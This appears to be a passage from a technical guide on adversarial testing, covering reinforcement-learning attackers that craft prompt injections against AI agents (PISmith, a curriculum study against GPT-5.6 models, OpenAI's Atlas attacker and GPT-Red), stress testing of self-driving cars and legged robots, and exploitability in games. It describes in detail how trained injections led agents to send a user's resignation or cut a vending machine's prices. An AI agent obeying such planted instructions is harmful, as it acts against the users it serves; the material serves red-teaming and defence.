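where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. (In practice a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) Suppose one text out of eight succeeds. Then r̄ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33, so the successful text has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training makes the successful text more likely and the others slightly less likely.

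If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing about what works. The same happens if all eight succeed. A group is informative only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of an informative group is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

For K = 8 and s = 1%, this is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, since the last term is negligible. If s is 0.01%, the chance falls to about 0.08%.

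The sample agreement allowed 200,000 emails to an isolated copy, which makes 25,000 groups of eight. At a success rate of 1%, the attacker would learn something from about 1,900 of those groups. At 0.01%, it would learn from only about 20. Larger groups would not help. At the lower rate, the attacker would learn from about 0.64% of groups of 64, which is eight times the share for groups of eight, but each group would also use eight times as many emails.

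### PISmith: making more of rare successes

Even when a few attempts succeed, ordinary GRPO often fails to build on them. Yin and colleagues identify two reasons. The attacker overfits to the first successful texts and starts producing near-copies of them, so it stops exploring before finding a method that works widely. Also, when successes are very rare, failures dominate the update, even though they provide little information about what to try next.

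Their method, released in March 2026, counters the first problem by rewarding variety. It measures the attacker's *entropy*, which is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it almost always picks the same one. If entropy falls below a set level, the attacker earns a bonus for raising it, and the bonus is larger when its attacks rarely succeed. The bonus stops above that level to keep the attacker from producing random words.

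To address the second problem, the method multiplies the advantage of each successful text by

1 + (γ_max − 1) · (τ − r̄) / τ

whenever the share of successes r̄ is below a threshold τ. With γ_max = 5, the multiplier is close to 5 when successes are very rare, 3 when r̄ is half the threshold, and 1 from the threshold upward.

The attacker was a small open model, Qwen3-4B, trained on 100 question-answering examples against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model built to resist prompt injection. On 13 sets of tasks, 12 of them new to the attacker, a single attempt succeeded 87% of the time on average, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in nearly every case. With ordinary GRPO, the corresponding rates were 5% and 13%. The single-attempt rate fell to 57% without the extra weight on successes and to 9% without the variety bonus, so the extra weight is of little use if the attacker has stopped exploring.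 The tasks involved answering questions and processing documents, with a language model as the judge, and the target had no tools to misuse.

The attacker succeeded less often against agents, and its success depended heavily on its training data. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, it succeeded within ten attempts in 38% of cases after training on office tasks alone. Adding tasks from GitHub raised this to 75%, so a tester who used only office tasks would have underestimated the attack's success rate by about half.

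### Choosing the practice targets

Neither remedy can help when the attacker never succeeds. By September 2026 this had become usual with the strongest models. A later study, *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), used PISmith against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and the more resistant Terra. After direct training, the attacker succeeded in 0% of cases against either. RL-Hammer, an older method that trains on an undefended model and the real target at the same time, also scored 0%.

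The solution was a curriculum like the one in Go. The attacker, again Qwen3-4B, and the tasks stayed the same at every stage. The results depended on which models the attacker trained against. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Training targets, in order | Success against Luna | Success against Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested model only | 0% | 0% |
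| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Attackers that first practiced on GPT-5-nano reached an 87.5% success rate against Luna, compared with 1.4% for those that started on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is an easy target, but the attacker learned habits from it that were useless later. In the one case the paper examines closely, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini openly told the agent to abandon the user's task, which stronger models have learned to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and presented its own goal as part of it, and later attackers refined this approach.

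Yin and colleagues propose a test that takes little compute before each stage. The tester freezes the attacker, runs it against the candidates for the next stage and picks the most resistant one that it sometimes beats. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After further training against Luna, it succeeded against Terra in 1.9% of attempts, spread over 6.1% of the cases. At that point, fewer than about 6% of groups of eight attempts would have contained a success, but that was enough for training to raise the success rate to 45%.

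With no successes in 1,800 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 3/1,800, or about 0.17%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for random testing. A 0% result after direct training gives an owner weak evidence of safety, because Luna and Terra both produced that result.

The test set, AgentDyn, contains 560 cases involving GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks, and the attacker had trained on the GitHub cases. Within ten attempts, it succeeded against Terra in 58% of the GitHub cases, but in 45% of the everyday cases and 32% of the shopping cases. An adversary who gets only one chance to plant a text should expect the success rate per attempt, which was much lower, at 69.6% against Luna and 18.3% against Terra.

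### Attacks on models the attacker never met

Yin and colleagues ran the Terra-trained attacker, without further training, against six models from several developers. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 95% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-flash and 47% against GPT-6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model. Its lowest success rate was 22%, against Gemini-3.6-flash. One of the six models had been specially trained to resist prompt injection, but the attacker still succeeded against it in 87% of cases. Before its own training, the same small attacker model had a success rate of zero against five of the six models and 0.2% against the other.

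The attacker succeeded in only 7.3% of cases against Sol, the most resistant model in the GPT-5.6 family. The researchers could not afford to train directly against Sol, so the study doesn't show how much better an attacker trained against it would do. Their other results suggest that it might do much better. Further training raised the attacker's success rate against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same attacker succeeded in 73.9% of cases against version 1.3, although Meta had reported that the new version resisted injections better. An owner therefore can't assume that a routine update will stop an existing attacker.

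Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic about transfer in the slightly earlier *Agent Against Agent*. They write that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often work poorly on new targets and take tens of thousands of queries to train. In their alternative, a language model keeps notes on strategies that have worked, selects the relevant ones for each new case and revises its attack text over about ten attempts, all without changes to its weights. On a benchmark of only 21 cases, this method succeeded in 13 (62%) against GPT-5.1 and 9 (43%) against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester with a small query budget might still try this method first and use any successes to judge whether full training is feasible.

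### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

A company that tests its own agent has much better access. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. The agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the harmful tasks take many steps and give no reward until the end.

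Before the attacker settles on a text, it can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the draft, then returns all the agent's actions and its written reasoning. This feedback is far more informative than a pass or fail result. If the agent noticed and rejected the planted instruction, for example, its reasoning may show why. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outside users, and it hopes that having this access will help it find attacks before others do.

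In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker placed an email containing hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. The company then retrained the agent on such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It gave no success rates for the attacks before or after retraining, so outsiders cannot judge how much the retraining helped.

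### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a more general attacker trained from the weights of GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues report that its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models.

GPT-Red works under a fairly strict *threat model*, which defines what an adversary can see and do. It can alter one tool result or a small set of unprotected files, but it cannot change the user's own instruction files or how a tool works. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it is about to change. It can also query the target a limited number of times, through a simulator similar to the one used for Atlas. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack repeatedly worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

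GPT-Red and a varied population of defenders learned together. One round of training works as follows:

1. The training program selects a task, a defender, a goal and a place where an outsider could write, such as an email body.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, then submits one final text. The trial runs do not count towards the result.
3. Ordinary code and language models check the text against the threat model. If it breaks the limits, the attacker's reward is zero.
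4. The defender resumes its task with the text in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Both are then updated.

The third step limits the attacker to what a stranger could do. For instance, Wallace and colleagues may require the attacker's text to fit the format and length of a genuine tool result. When the attacker replaces a document with an image, the image must still contain the facts needed for the user's task. Otherwise the attacker could make the agent fail by removing information, which would not test whether the agent resists hidden instructions. The researchers say the checks work very well, but they base this on their own reading of examples and give no error rate.

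In joint training, the defender learns alongside the attacker instead of staying frozen as in the earlier sections. In controlled experiments with a different attacker, the success rate dipped when the defender learned to block one method and recovered when the attacker found another. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did better against its training target than jointly trained attackers did, but worse against other targets. This makes it less suitable for a company that wants to reuse its attacker on every new model, though a tester who has to assess one version of one agent may prefer it.

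### The comparison with human testers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in its own replica of scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026).

Part of this gap comes from being able to try attacks on the target. Wallace and colleagues ran the same test with GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and much better when it was allowed trial queries. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries, so its training also contributed. They add that the result does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would never produce.

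OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a system outside the simulator, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI says it disclosed the flaws. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attempted ten kinds of data theft against a coding agent. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier goals but stalled on the harder ones.

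### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train several earlier models. OpenAI reports that Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's *direct* injections, which arrive in a chat message and try to override the developer's instructions. One type of direct attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning, succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against Sol. OpenAI also says that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it does not refuse legitimate requests more often.

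The 0.05% figure is for kinds of attack the model had trained on. Wallace and colleagues also held out some datasets, the strongest half of a set of attacks, and all agentic coding from training. On these, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Grading errors make a perfect score impossible, but this range is probably a better guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

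When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives the figure as about 3.8% and warns that hundreds or thousands of attempts would still produce many successes. That is true across many users, but the risk to a single user grows more slowly with repeated attempts because every attempt fails in some situations. In *Climbing the Hill*, 2.9% of single attempts against Sol succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded in about 25% of cases, but the measured figure was 7.3%.

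All of these are OpenAI's results about its own product. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red private because it would be a powerful tool for criminals, but nobody else can therefore repeat the measurements. The closest thing to an outside check is the curriculum study, whose attacker beat Luna in 93.8% of cases within ten attempts. The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because OpenAI's figures are for Sol or for "GPT-5.6" without a named variant, and the benchmarks differ. Still, a buyer who read only OpenAI's announcement would hardly expect a four-billion-parameter attacker to do so well against any model in the family.

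An attacker with a high success rate may be a poor source of training data. He et al. trained agents on attacks collected by PISmith and by RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith had succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. But after reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks failed in 47.5% of cases under the strongest of three new attacks, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

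They suggest that PISmith kept rewording the same few strategies, so the agent learned little from its extra successes. PISmith's data also gave the worse result in two of three other comparisons, but those differences were only one or two cases out of 40. Their own attacker gets an extra reward when it succeeds in a way that its earlier strategies do not explain. A tester can apply this idea without using their method by reporting how many distinct strategies the attacker found as well as how often it succeeded.

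### An owner's access and an outsider's

GPT-Red and the attacker in *Climbing the Hill* worked under very different conditions:

| | GPT-Red | *Climbing the Hill* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-4B, which anyone can download |
| Feedback during training | Sometimes the target's full record of the episode, often with token probabilities | Success or failure |
| Trials before the final text | Several, with revisions | None |
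| Practice targets | Many defenders, some learning alongside it | Three models, through their public interfaces |
| Limit on the work | Computing power on the scale of a production model | Too little money to train against Sol |

The outsiders' results show that an adversary can find serious weaknesses in a current model without OpenAI's resources. The outsiders needed a series of practice targets, which commercial model families provide through their smaller and older versions. The researchers say they followed the providers' terms of use.

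The football-playing attackers in an earlier section needed the target's internal activations while they played. An injection can be used without such access once the attacker has written it. The system's owner may need private reasoning records and thousands of simulated trials to find one, but a stranger who obtains the text can send it in an ordinary email. A test report should therefore state the access used to find the attack separately from the access needed to carry it out.

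Wallace and colleagues note that their competition test left out safeguards that operate outside the model, so it overstates a real adversary's chances of success. A short trial on the live service, such as the 200-email trial in the sample agreement, would help show how much these safeguards reduce the success rate.

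## Vehicles and robots: which induced failures count

If the tester rewards every collision, the attacker will learn to ram the self-driving car, because that is the easiest way to cause a crash. The tester will learn nothing about the car's policy from those crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the target's lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. GPT-Red's training program gives invalid attacks no reward. In physical settings, the tester has to define "invalid" using physical limits, traffic rules, plausible behaviour and a check that a competent driver or controller could have done better.

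### Physical limits

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against the controllers of four-legged robots. They ruled out absurd disturbances, such as pushing a 50-kilogram robot with 10,000 newtons, about 20 times its weight. They also limited how fast a disturbance could change, because an attacker trained without this limit tends to jump back and forth between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so going from zero to the maximum took at least 0.2 seconds. A penalty on large weights in the attacker's network smoothed its output further.

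These limits are best based on measurements. For example, Shi and colleagues had a robot walk across a flat indoor floor and compared its estimate of its own orientation with motion-capture recordings. The estimate was off by almost 3° at worst, and they let their attacker introduce errors of up to 3°.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues developed *adaptive stress testing* for aircraft, and other researchers later applied it to cars. It makes plausibility part of the reward. The attacker controls the *disturbances*, which are the things in the environment that vary by chance, such as wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The tester supplies a model p(x | s) of how probable each disturbance x is in state s, built from recorded data or expert judgement. The attacker then looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

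maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T ∈ E

E is the set of states that the tester counts as failures. Training works as follows:

1. The simulator returns to its starting state.
2. At each step the attacker chooses a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the target respond, and returns the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
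3. The attacker receives log p(x | s) as its reward for the step. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total ranks whole sequences by their probability.
4. If the episode ends in a failure, the attacker receives a bonus R_E. Otherwise it loses d, a measure of how far the episode was from a failure, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles.
5. The learning algorithm updates the attacker, and the next episode begins.

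Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing and the attacker has found two four-step paths to a collision. In one, the pedestrian walks normally for three steps, each with probability 0.9, and then leaps in front of the car, with probability 0.0001. In the other, the car's sensor slightly misjudges the pedestrian's position at all four steps, with probability 0.2 each time.

| Path | Probability | Sum of (natural) logarithms |
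| --- | --- | --- |
| Leap, collision | 0.9³ × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00007 | −9.5 |
| Sensor errors, collision | 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 | −6.4 |
| Nothing unusual, no collision | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | −0.4 |

The sensor errors are about 22 times as probable as the leap, so the attacker chooses them. They are also more useful to the owner, who can improve how the car handles uncertain measurements.

The last row shows why the bonus matters. If the car misses the pedestrian by two metres, the uneventful path scores −0.4 − 2 = −2.4, which is better than either collision would score without a bonus. With R_E = 100, the path with sensor errors gets the highest score, 93.6. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that an attacker rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never find a failure.

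Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 simulated encounters, while random simulation found none at any of the computing budgets they compared. They started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and many of the failures required very unusual flying, so the 18% is not a failure rate for the system.

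The search also found a design problem in encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received the same instruction and kept converging. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

Which failure a test identifies as most probable depends on its probability model. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing and found a real weakness in its driving program, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. But their model assumes that pedestrians on average keep walking at the same speed whatever the car does. They acknowledge that real people may react to the car, which would change the most probable failure.

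### Who was at fault?

A probability model does not always stop the attacker from ramming the target. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used adaptive stress testing on two cars approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on each side. They asked for 25 failures, and in every one the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to it.

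They tried two changes to the reward. One gave the attacker a larger reward for failures that differed from those it had already found. With this change, the attacker produced four failures in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed too closely. The pedestrian still caused the other 15, so rewarding variety alone did not solve the problem.

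The other change used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of driving rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone obeyed them. For a car travelling at speed v₁ behind another at v₂, the rules give a minimum safe distance of

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v₂² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration allowed, b_min is the braking the rear car must at least apply, and b_max is the hardest braking possible for the front car. Similar formulas cover sideways distance and oncoming traffic. Once a situation is dangerous, a car that does not brake as the rules require is driving improperly. Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had driven improperly for more than a set share of the episode.

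In a test with one car and one pedestrian, most of the collisions found with the original reward were not the car's fault. With the new reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most, the car drove improperly for over a quarter of the episode. In one, sensor noise caused the car to drive into the pedestrian without stopping.

The choice of parameters can decide who is at fault. Corso and colleagues used 0.98 m/s² for acceleration and 6.86 m/s² for braking, and set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacted instantly. With these values, the safe distance for a car at 12.5 m/s behind another at 11.1 m/s is 2.4 metres. With a response time of one second, it is 17.3 metres. A car following at 10 metres would be at fault only with the longer response time, so the tester and the owner should agree on the values before training starts.

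### Could a competent driver have avoided it?

A car can obey every rule and still miss an easy chance to prevent a crash. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, check for this by rewinding the simulation from the collision by one reaction time, changing the driver and running it again. For example, with 0.1-second simulation steps and a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, if the collision happens at step 84, the new run starts eight steps earlier, at step 76. The other vehicles react to the new driver instead of repeating their recorded movements.

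The new driver can be the same program with different settings. The tester then searches for settings that avoid the crash, which also gives the developers a hint about how to fix it. The new driver can also be a cautious substitute that always chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk of a later failure. Nishiyama and colleagues did not use a substitute that brakes as hard as possible, because it might cause a rear-end collision.

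If the new driver avoids the crash, the crash was avoidable. If the new driver also crashes, the original driver may still be at fault, because the decisive mistake may have come earlier, such as entering the junction too fast. The tester can repeat the check from several earlier points, although the further back a run starts, the less it resembles the original episode. A search for better settings also benefits from hindsight. Settings that prevent one crash may cause others, so the tester should try them on a wider set of episodes.

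Lee and colleagues built a similar comparison into the attacker's training. They ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. The attacker earned a reward for making ACAS X fail where TCAS succeeded. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths where this happened. When the researchers swapped the two systems, it found 39 where TCAS failed and ACAS X succeeded. Each path shows a failure that at least one existing system could prevent. An owner can use the same method to check whether an update has introduced new weaknesses.

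The attacks that Peng and colleagues made with bystander cars in 2025 also need these checks. To find out how many of the targets' failures reflect bad driving, a tester could replace the targets with a cautious driver, rerun the failed episodes, and report the share that the driver completes safely.

### A real car in virtual traffic

Adaptive stress testing finds probable failures, but it does not estimate how often a car would crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to do this. Most of the vehicles behave like the human drivers in recorded data, and only selected vehicles make hostile moves, at selected moments. Each crash then counts in proportion to how likely the episode would have been in ordinary traffic:

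crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

I(xᵢ) is 1 if episode i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of the episode in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the trained traffic. Suppose ordinary drivers cut in sharply once in 10,000 opportunities and a trained vehicle does so once in 10. If the rest of the episode is equally likely in both kinds of traffic, a crash that follows such a move counts as 0.001 of a crash.

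Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from. The "dense" method therefore trains only on the moments when a crash is near. In a preliminary experiment, it discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the attacker learned to cause more crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. That experiment rewarded every crash equally, and in one episode three cars boxed in the target together. Real drivers would hardly ever do this, so the weighting in the main experiments would give such an episode very little influence.

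On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused 3.2 crashes per 1,000 episodes, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash-rate estimates from trained and ordinary traffic agreed within their margins of error. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 episodes of trained traffic on average, compared with 190 million of ordinary traffic.

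They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator synchronised with the real car's movements. The urban track is part of Mcity, a University of Michigan facility, which says virtual vehicles can create situations that are rare on the road. The crash estimate reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban track. With ordinary traffic, this would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

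The track tests confirmed that the trained traffic could make the driving software fail in a physical car. They did not independently confirm the crash rates, because nobody could drive 20 million comparison tests. They also give little evidence of how well the car's sensors would detect real vehicles. Feng and colleagues say they focused on road layout and moving vehicles and left other conditions, such as weather, for later work.

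Weighting manoeuvres by how common they are suits the study of accidents, but someone who wants to cause a crash does not choose manoeuvres that way. Against a deliberate attacker, a rare manoeuvre can be a valid test as long as a real vehicle could perform it and a competent driver could have avoided the crash. The test report should therefore say whether it estimates risk in ordinary traffic or resistance to sabotage.

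### Four-legged robots

Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple walking controller for the robot ANYmal in simulation. The trained attacker made the robot fall every time with pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction. Four standard tests that used pushes in the same range never made it fall in 1,000 trials. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and three succeeded.

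Their harder target was a controller from the winning team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition held in real underground environments. The attacker could alter three things:

| What the attacker alters | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Walking commands | 0.5 m/s forward, backward or sideways; 0.5 rad/s turning |
| The robot's estimate of its orientation | 3° about each axis |
| Pushes on the feet | 15 newtons |

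No single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. When the researchers trained the attacker on the reverse of a walking controller's reward, it learned to make the robot walk badly without falling. It learned to make the robot fall when they penalised it for every step the robot stayed up and added smaller rewards for tilting, shaking and overloading the motors.

In the hardware test, the attacker used only commands and orientation errors, because the researchers could not accurately reproduce the simulated pushes. As in the simulation, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3° and stayed upright when the researchers scaled the errors down to 2°. This is good evidence that the weakness lies in the controller and not just in the simulator. Shi and colleagues did not estimate a failure rate, so the test does not show how often the attack would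 work on real robots.

The falls were also avoidable. After further training, the controller withstood new attacks with orientation errors of up to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot.

It is less clear what kind of threat the attack represents. Errors of nearly 3° occur naturally, but the attacker chose a sequence of errors to suit the robot's movements, and Shi and colleagues did not estimate how likely such a sequence is. An outsider also can't normally change the robot's orientation estimate. An owner should probably treat the result as a measure of the robot's safety margin, unless the test also finds a way for an intruder to do so.

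### Moving from the simulator to the machine

An attacker will exploit errors in the simulator as readily as errors in the target. For example, if a simulated foot slips in a way no real foot would, the attacker may learn to provoke that slip. The attack will then have a high success rate in simulation but fail on the real robot.

The tester can screen for such errors before using any hardware. The first step is to reproduce the attack in the original simulator. If seeds determine all of the simulator's random events, as in the version of adaptive stress testing that Lee and colleagues used for ACAS X, a saved list of seeds will repeat the failure exactly. The tester then varies friction, mass, motor strength and sensor delay within the range the real machine might have. If the target still fails in 180 of 200 variations, the failure is a good candidate for a hardware test. If it fails in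 only six, all with nearly the same friction, the simulator is the more likely cause.

These variations change the numbers in the simulator but not its equations, so all 200 could share the same error. A second simulator that calculates contact forces differently is a stronger check.

The tester can replay a recorded sequence of disturbances or let the trained attacker react during the episode. Even if the weakness is real, a recording may stop working after a second because the robot's posture is slightly different, while the trained attacker can adjust. Trying both is useful because an attack that works from a recording is much easier for someone else to repeat.

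### What makes a hardware test safe enough

Shi and colleagues kept the robot on flat ground, although their attacker had learned in simulation to steer it to the edge of a staircase. They also stopped each test before the robot hit the floor and applied no attacker-controlled pushes. Feng and colleagues made the other traffic virtual to avoid physical collisions with it.

A tester who stops a run early has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. One option is to run the simulation without the stop, find the tilt angle from which the robot almost never recovers, and count reaching that angle on the real machine as a fall. For vehicles, the tester can count a near miss as a failure, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) does.

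Before the first run, the tester and the owner should have these safeguards in place:

- A separate program, which the attacker cannot change, keeps every disturbance within the agreed limits.
- The attack starts at a fraction of its full strength and increases in small steps, with a review after each.
- One person does nothing but watch the machine and operate an emergency stop that does not depend on the software under test.
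- A slack harness catches a walking robot if it falls, without holding it up while it walks.
- Nobody stands within reach of the machine, and dummies or virtual figures take the place of pedestrians.

The emergency stop needs its own test, because cutting the power is not always safe. A walking robot may collapse when its motors lose power, and a car needs room to brake. A car moving at 15 m/s, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², travels 15 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 37.5 metres before it stops. The clear area must extend farther than that in every direction the attacker could send the car.

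Some failures are too dangerous to repeat on hardware, even with these precautions. If a single faulty safeguard could lead to an injury, the tester should reproduce the failure only in simulation and report it as unconfirmed on hardware.

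## Measuring what an attack shows

A win rate is hard to interpret by itself. An attacker that wins 60% of its games may have found a serious flaw or may simply play well, and one that wins none may have met a sound target or may have learned nothing. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs several comparisons and a definition of weakness that doesn't depend on any particular attacker.

### Exploitability

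In a zero-sum game, the *value* is the average result a side can guarantee itself by perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors it is zero, because a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even against anyone. The *exploitability* of a policy π is how much more than this the best possible opponent would earn against it:

exploitability(π) = max_α u(α, π) − v*

Here u(α, π) is the average result of an attacker α against π, and v* is the value of the game for the attacker's side. If the target plays both sides, as in Go, the usual measure is the average over the two.

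Against the target in the earlier example (rock 50%, paper 30%, scissors 20%), paper earned 0.3 a round, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. No mixture of moves can beat the best single move, so the target's exploitability is 0.3. A half-trained attacker that plays paper 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each earns

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.12

A tester who knew only this result could conclude that the exploitability is at least 0.12. No attacker can earn more than the best possible attacker, so every trained attacker gives a lower bound. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents, reports the attacker's result as a share of the maximum. In this example, the share is 0.12 / 0.3 = 40%. Testers can report this share only when they can calculate the maximum.

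### Approximate best response

The policy that earns the maximum is the *best response* to the target. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that calculating it exactly requires going through the entire game. This takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards, but is impossible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. They therefore used reinforcement learning and search to train an attacker, which they called an *approximate best response*. Their method took 150 seconds in Leduc poker, five million times as long as the exact calculation, so exact calculation is the better choice when the problem is small enough.

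Small games are still useful for checking the method. In Leduc poker and a dice game, attackers with neural networks found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. The team also tried a simplified Texas hold'em against three crude players whose exploitability was known, and compared the trained attacker with a search method that relies on a hand-written poker rule:

| Target | Share found by the trained attacker | Share found by the hand-written method |
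| --- | --- | --- |
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The trained attacker missed almost a third of the weakness of a player who calls every bet. The hand-written rule happens to assume such an opponent, but it did badly against random play. Each result is a valid lower bound on the player's weakness, so the highest is the closest to the true value. A tester therefore gets a better bound by trying unrelated methods and keeping the highest result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers, each by a different method, and *NashDreamer* (2026) takes the best of ten training seeds.

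In games that end in a win or loss, exploitability can be the same for players of very different skill. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by the amount of training it takes.

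### An exploit or just a better player?

The first comparison is with opponents that have not trained against the target, such as the ordinary, random and motionless ones in the robot experiments of 2019. Random opponents can do surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues found that a KataGo network a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. A tester should run such opponents first, since doing so takes almost no effort.

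Ordinary opponents can also win more often than the attacker does. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes an attacker that won 59% of games against a specially retrained KataGo, while an older, normal KataGo network won 66% against the same target. The win rates alone understate the threat from the attacker, because it was trained with 26% as much computing power as the target, compared with 77% for the normal network, and it won with the ring trap.

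The attacker's compute as a share of the target's is thus a useful second figure. A copy of the target wins half its games against the original, so a 50% win rate is nothing unusual for an attacker that needed as much compute as the target. The share should come with the raw amounts, because estimates of a target's training compute vary. The 14% given earlier for the strongest attacker on KataGo is based on a training time for KataGo of 15,881 days on one V100 processor, which Wang and colleagues describe as a minimum. The later study's estimate for the same network is 21,681 days, which lowers the share to 10%.

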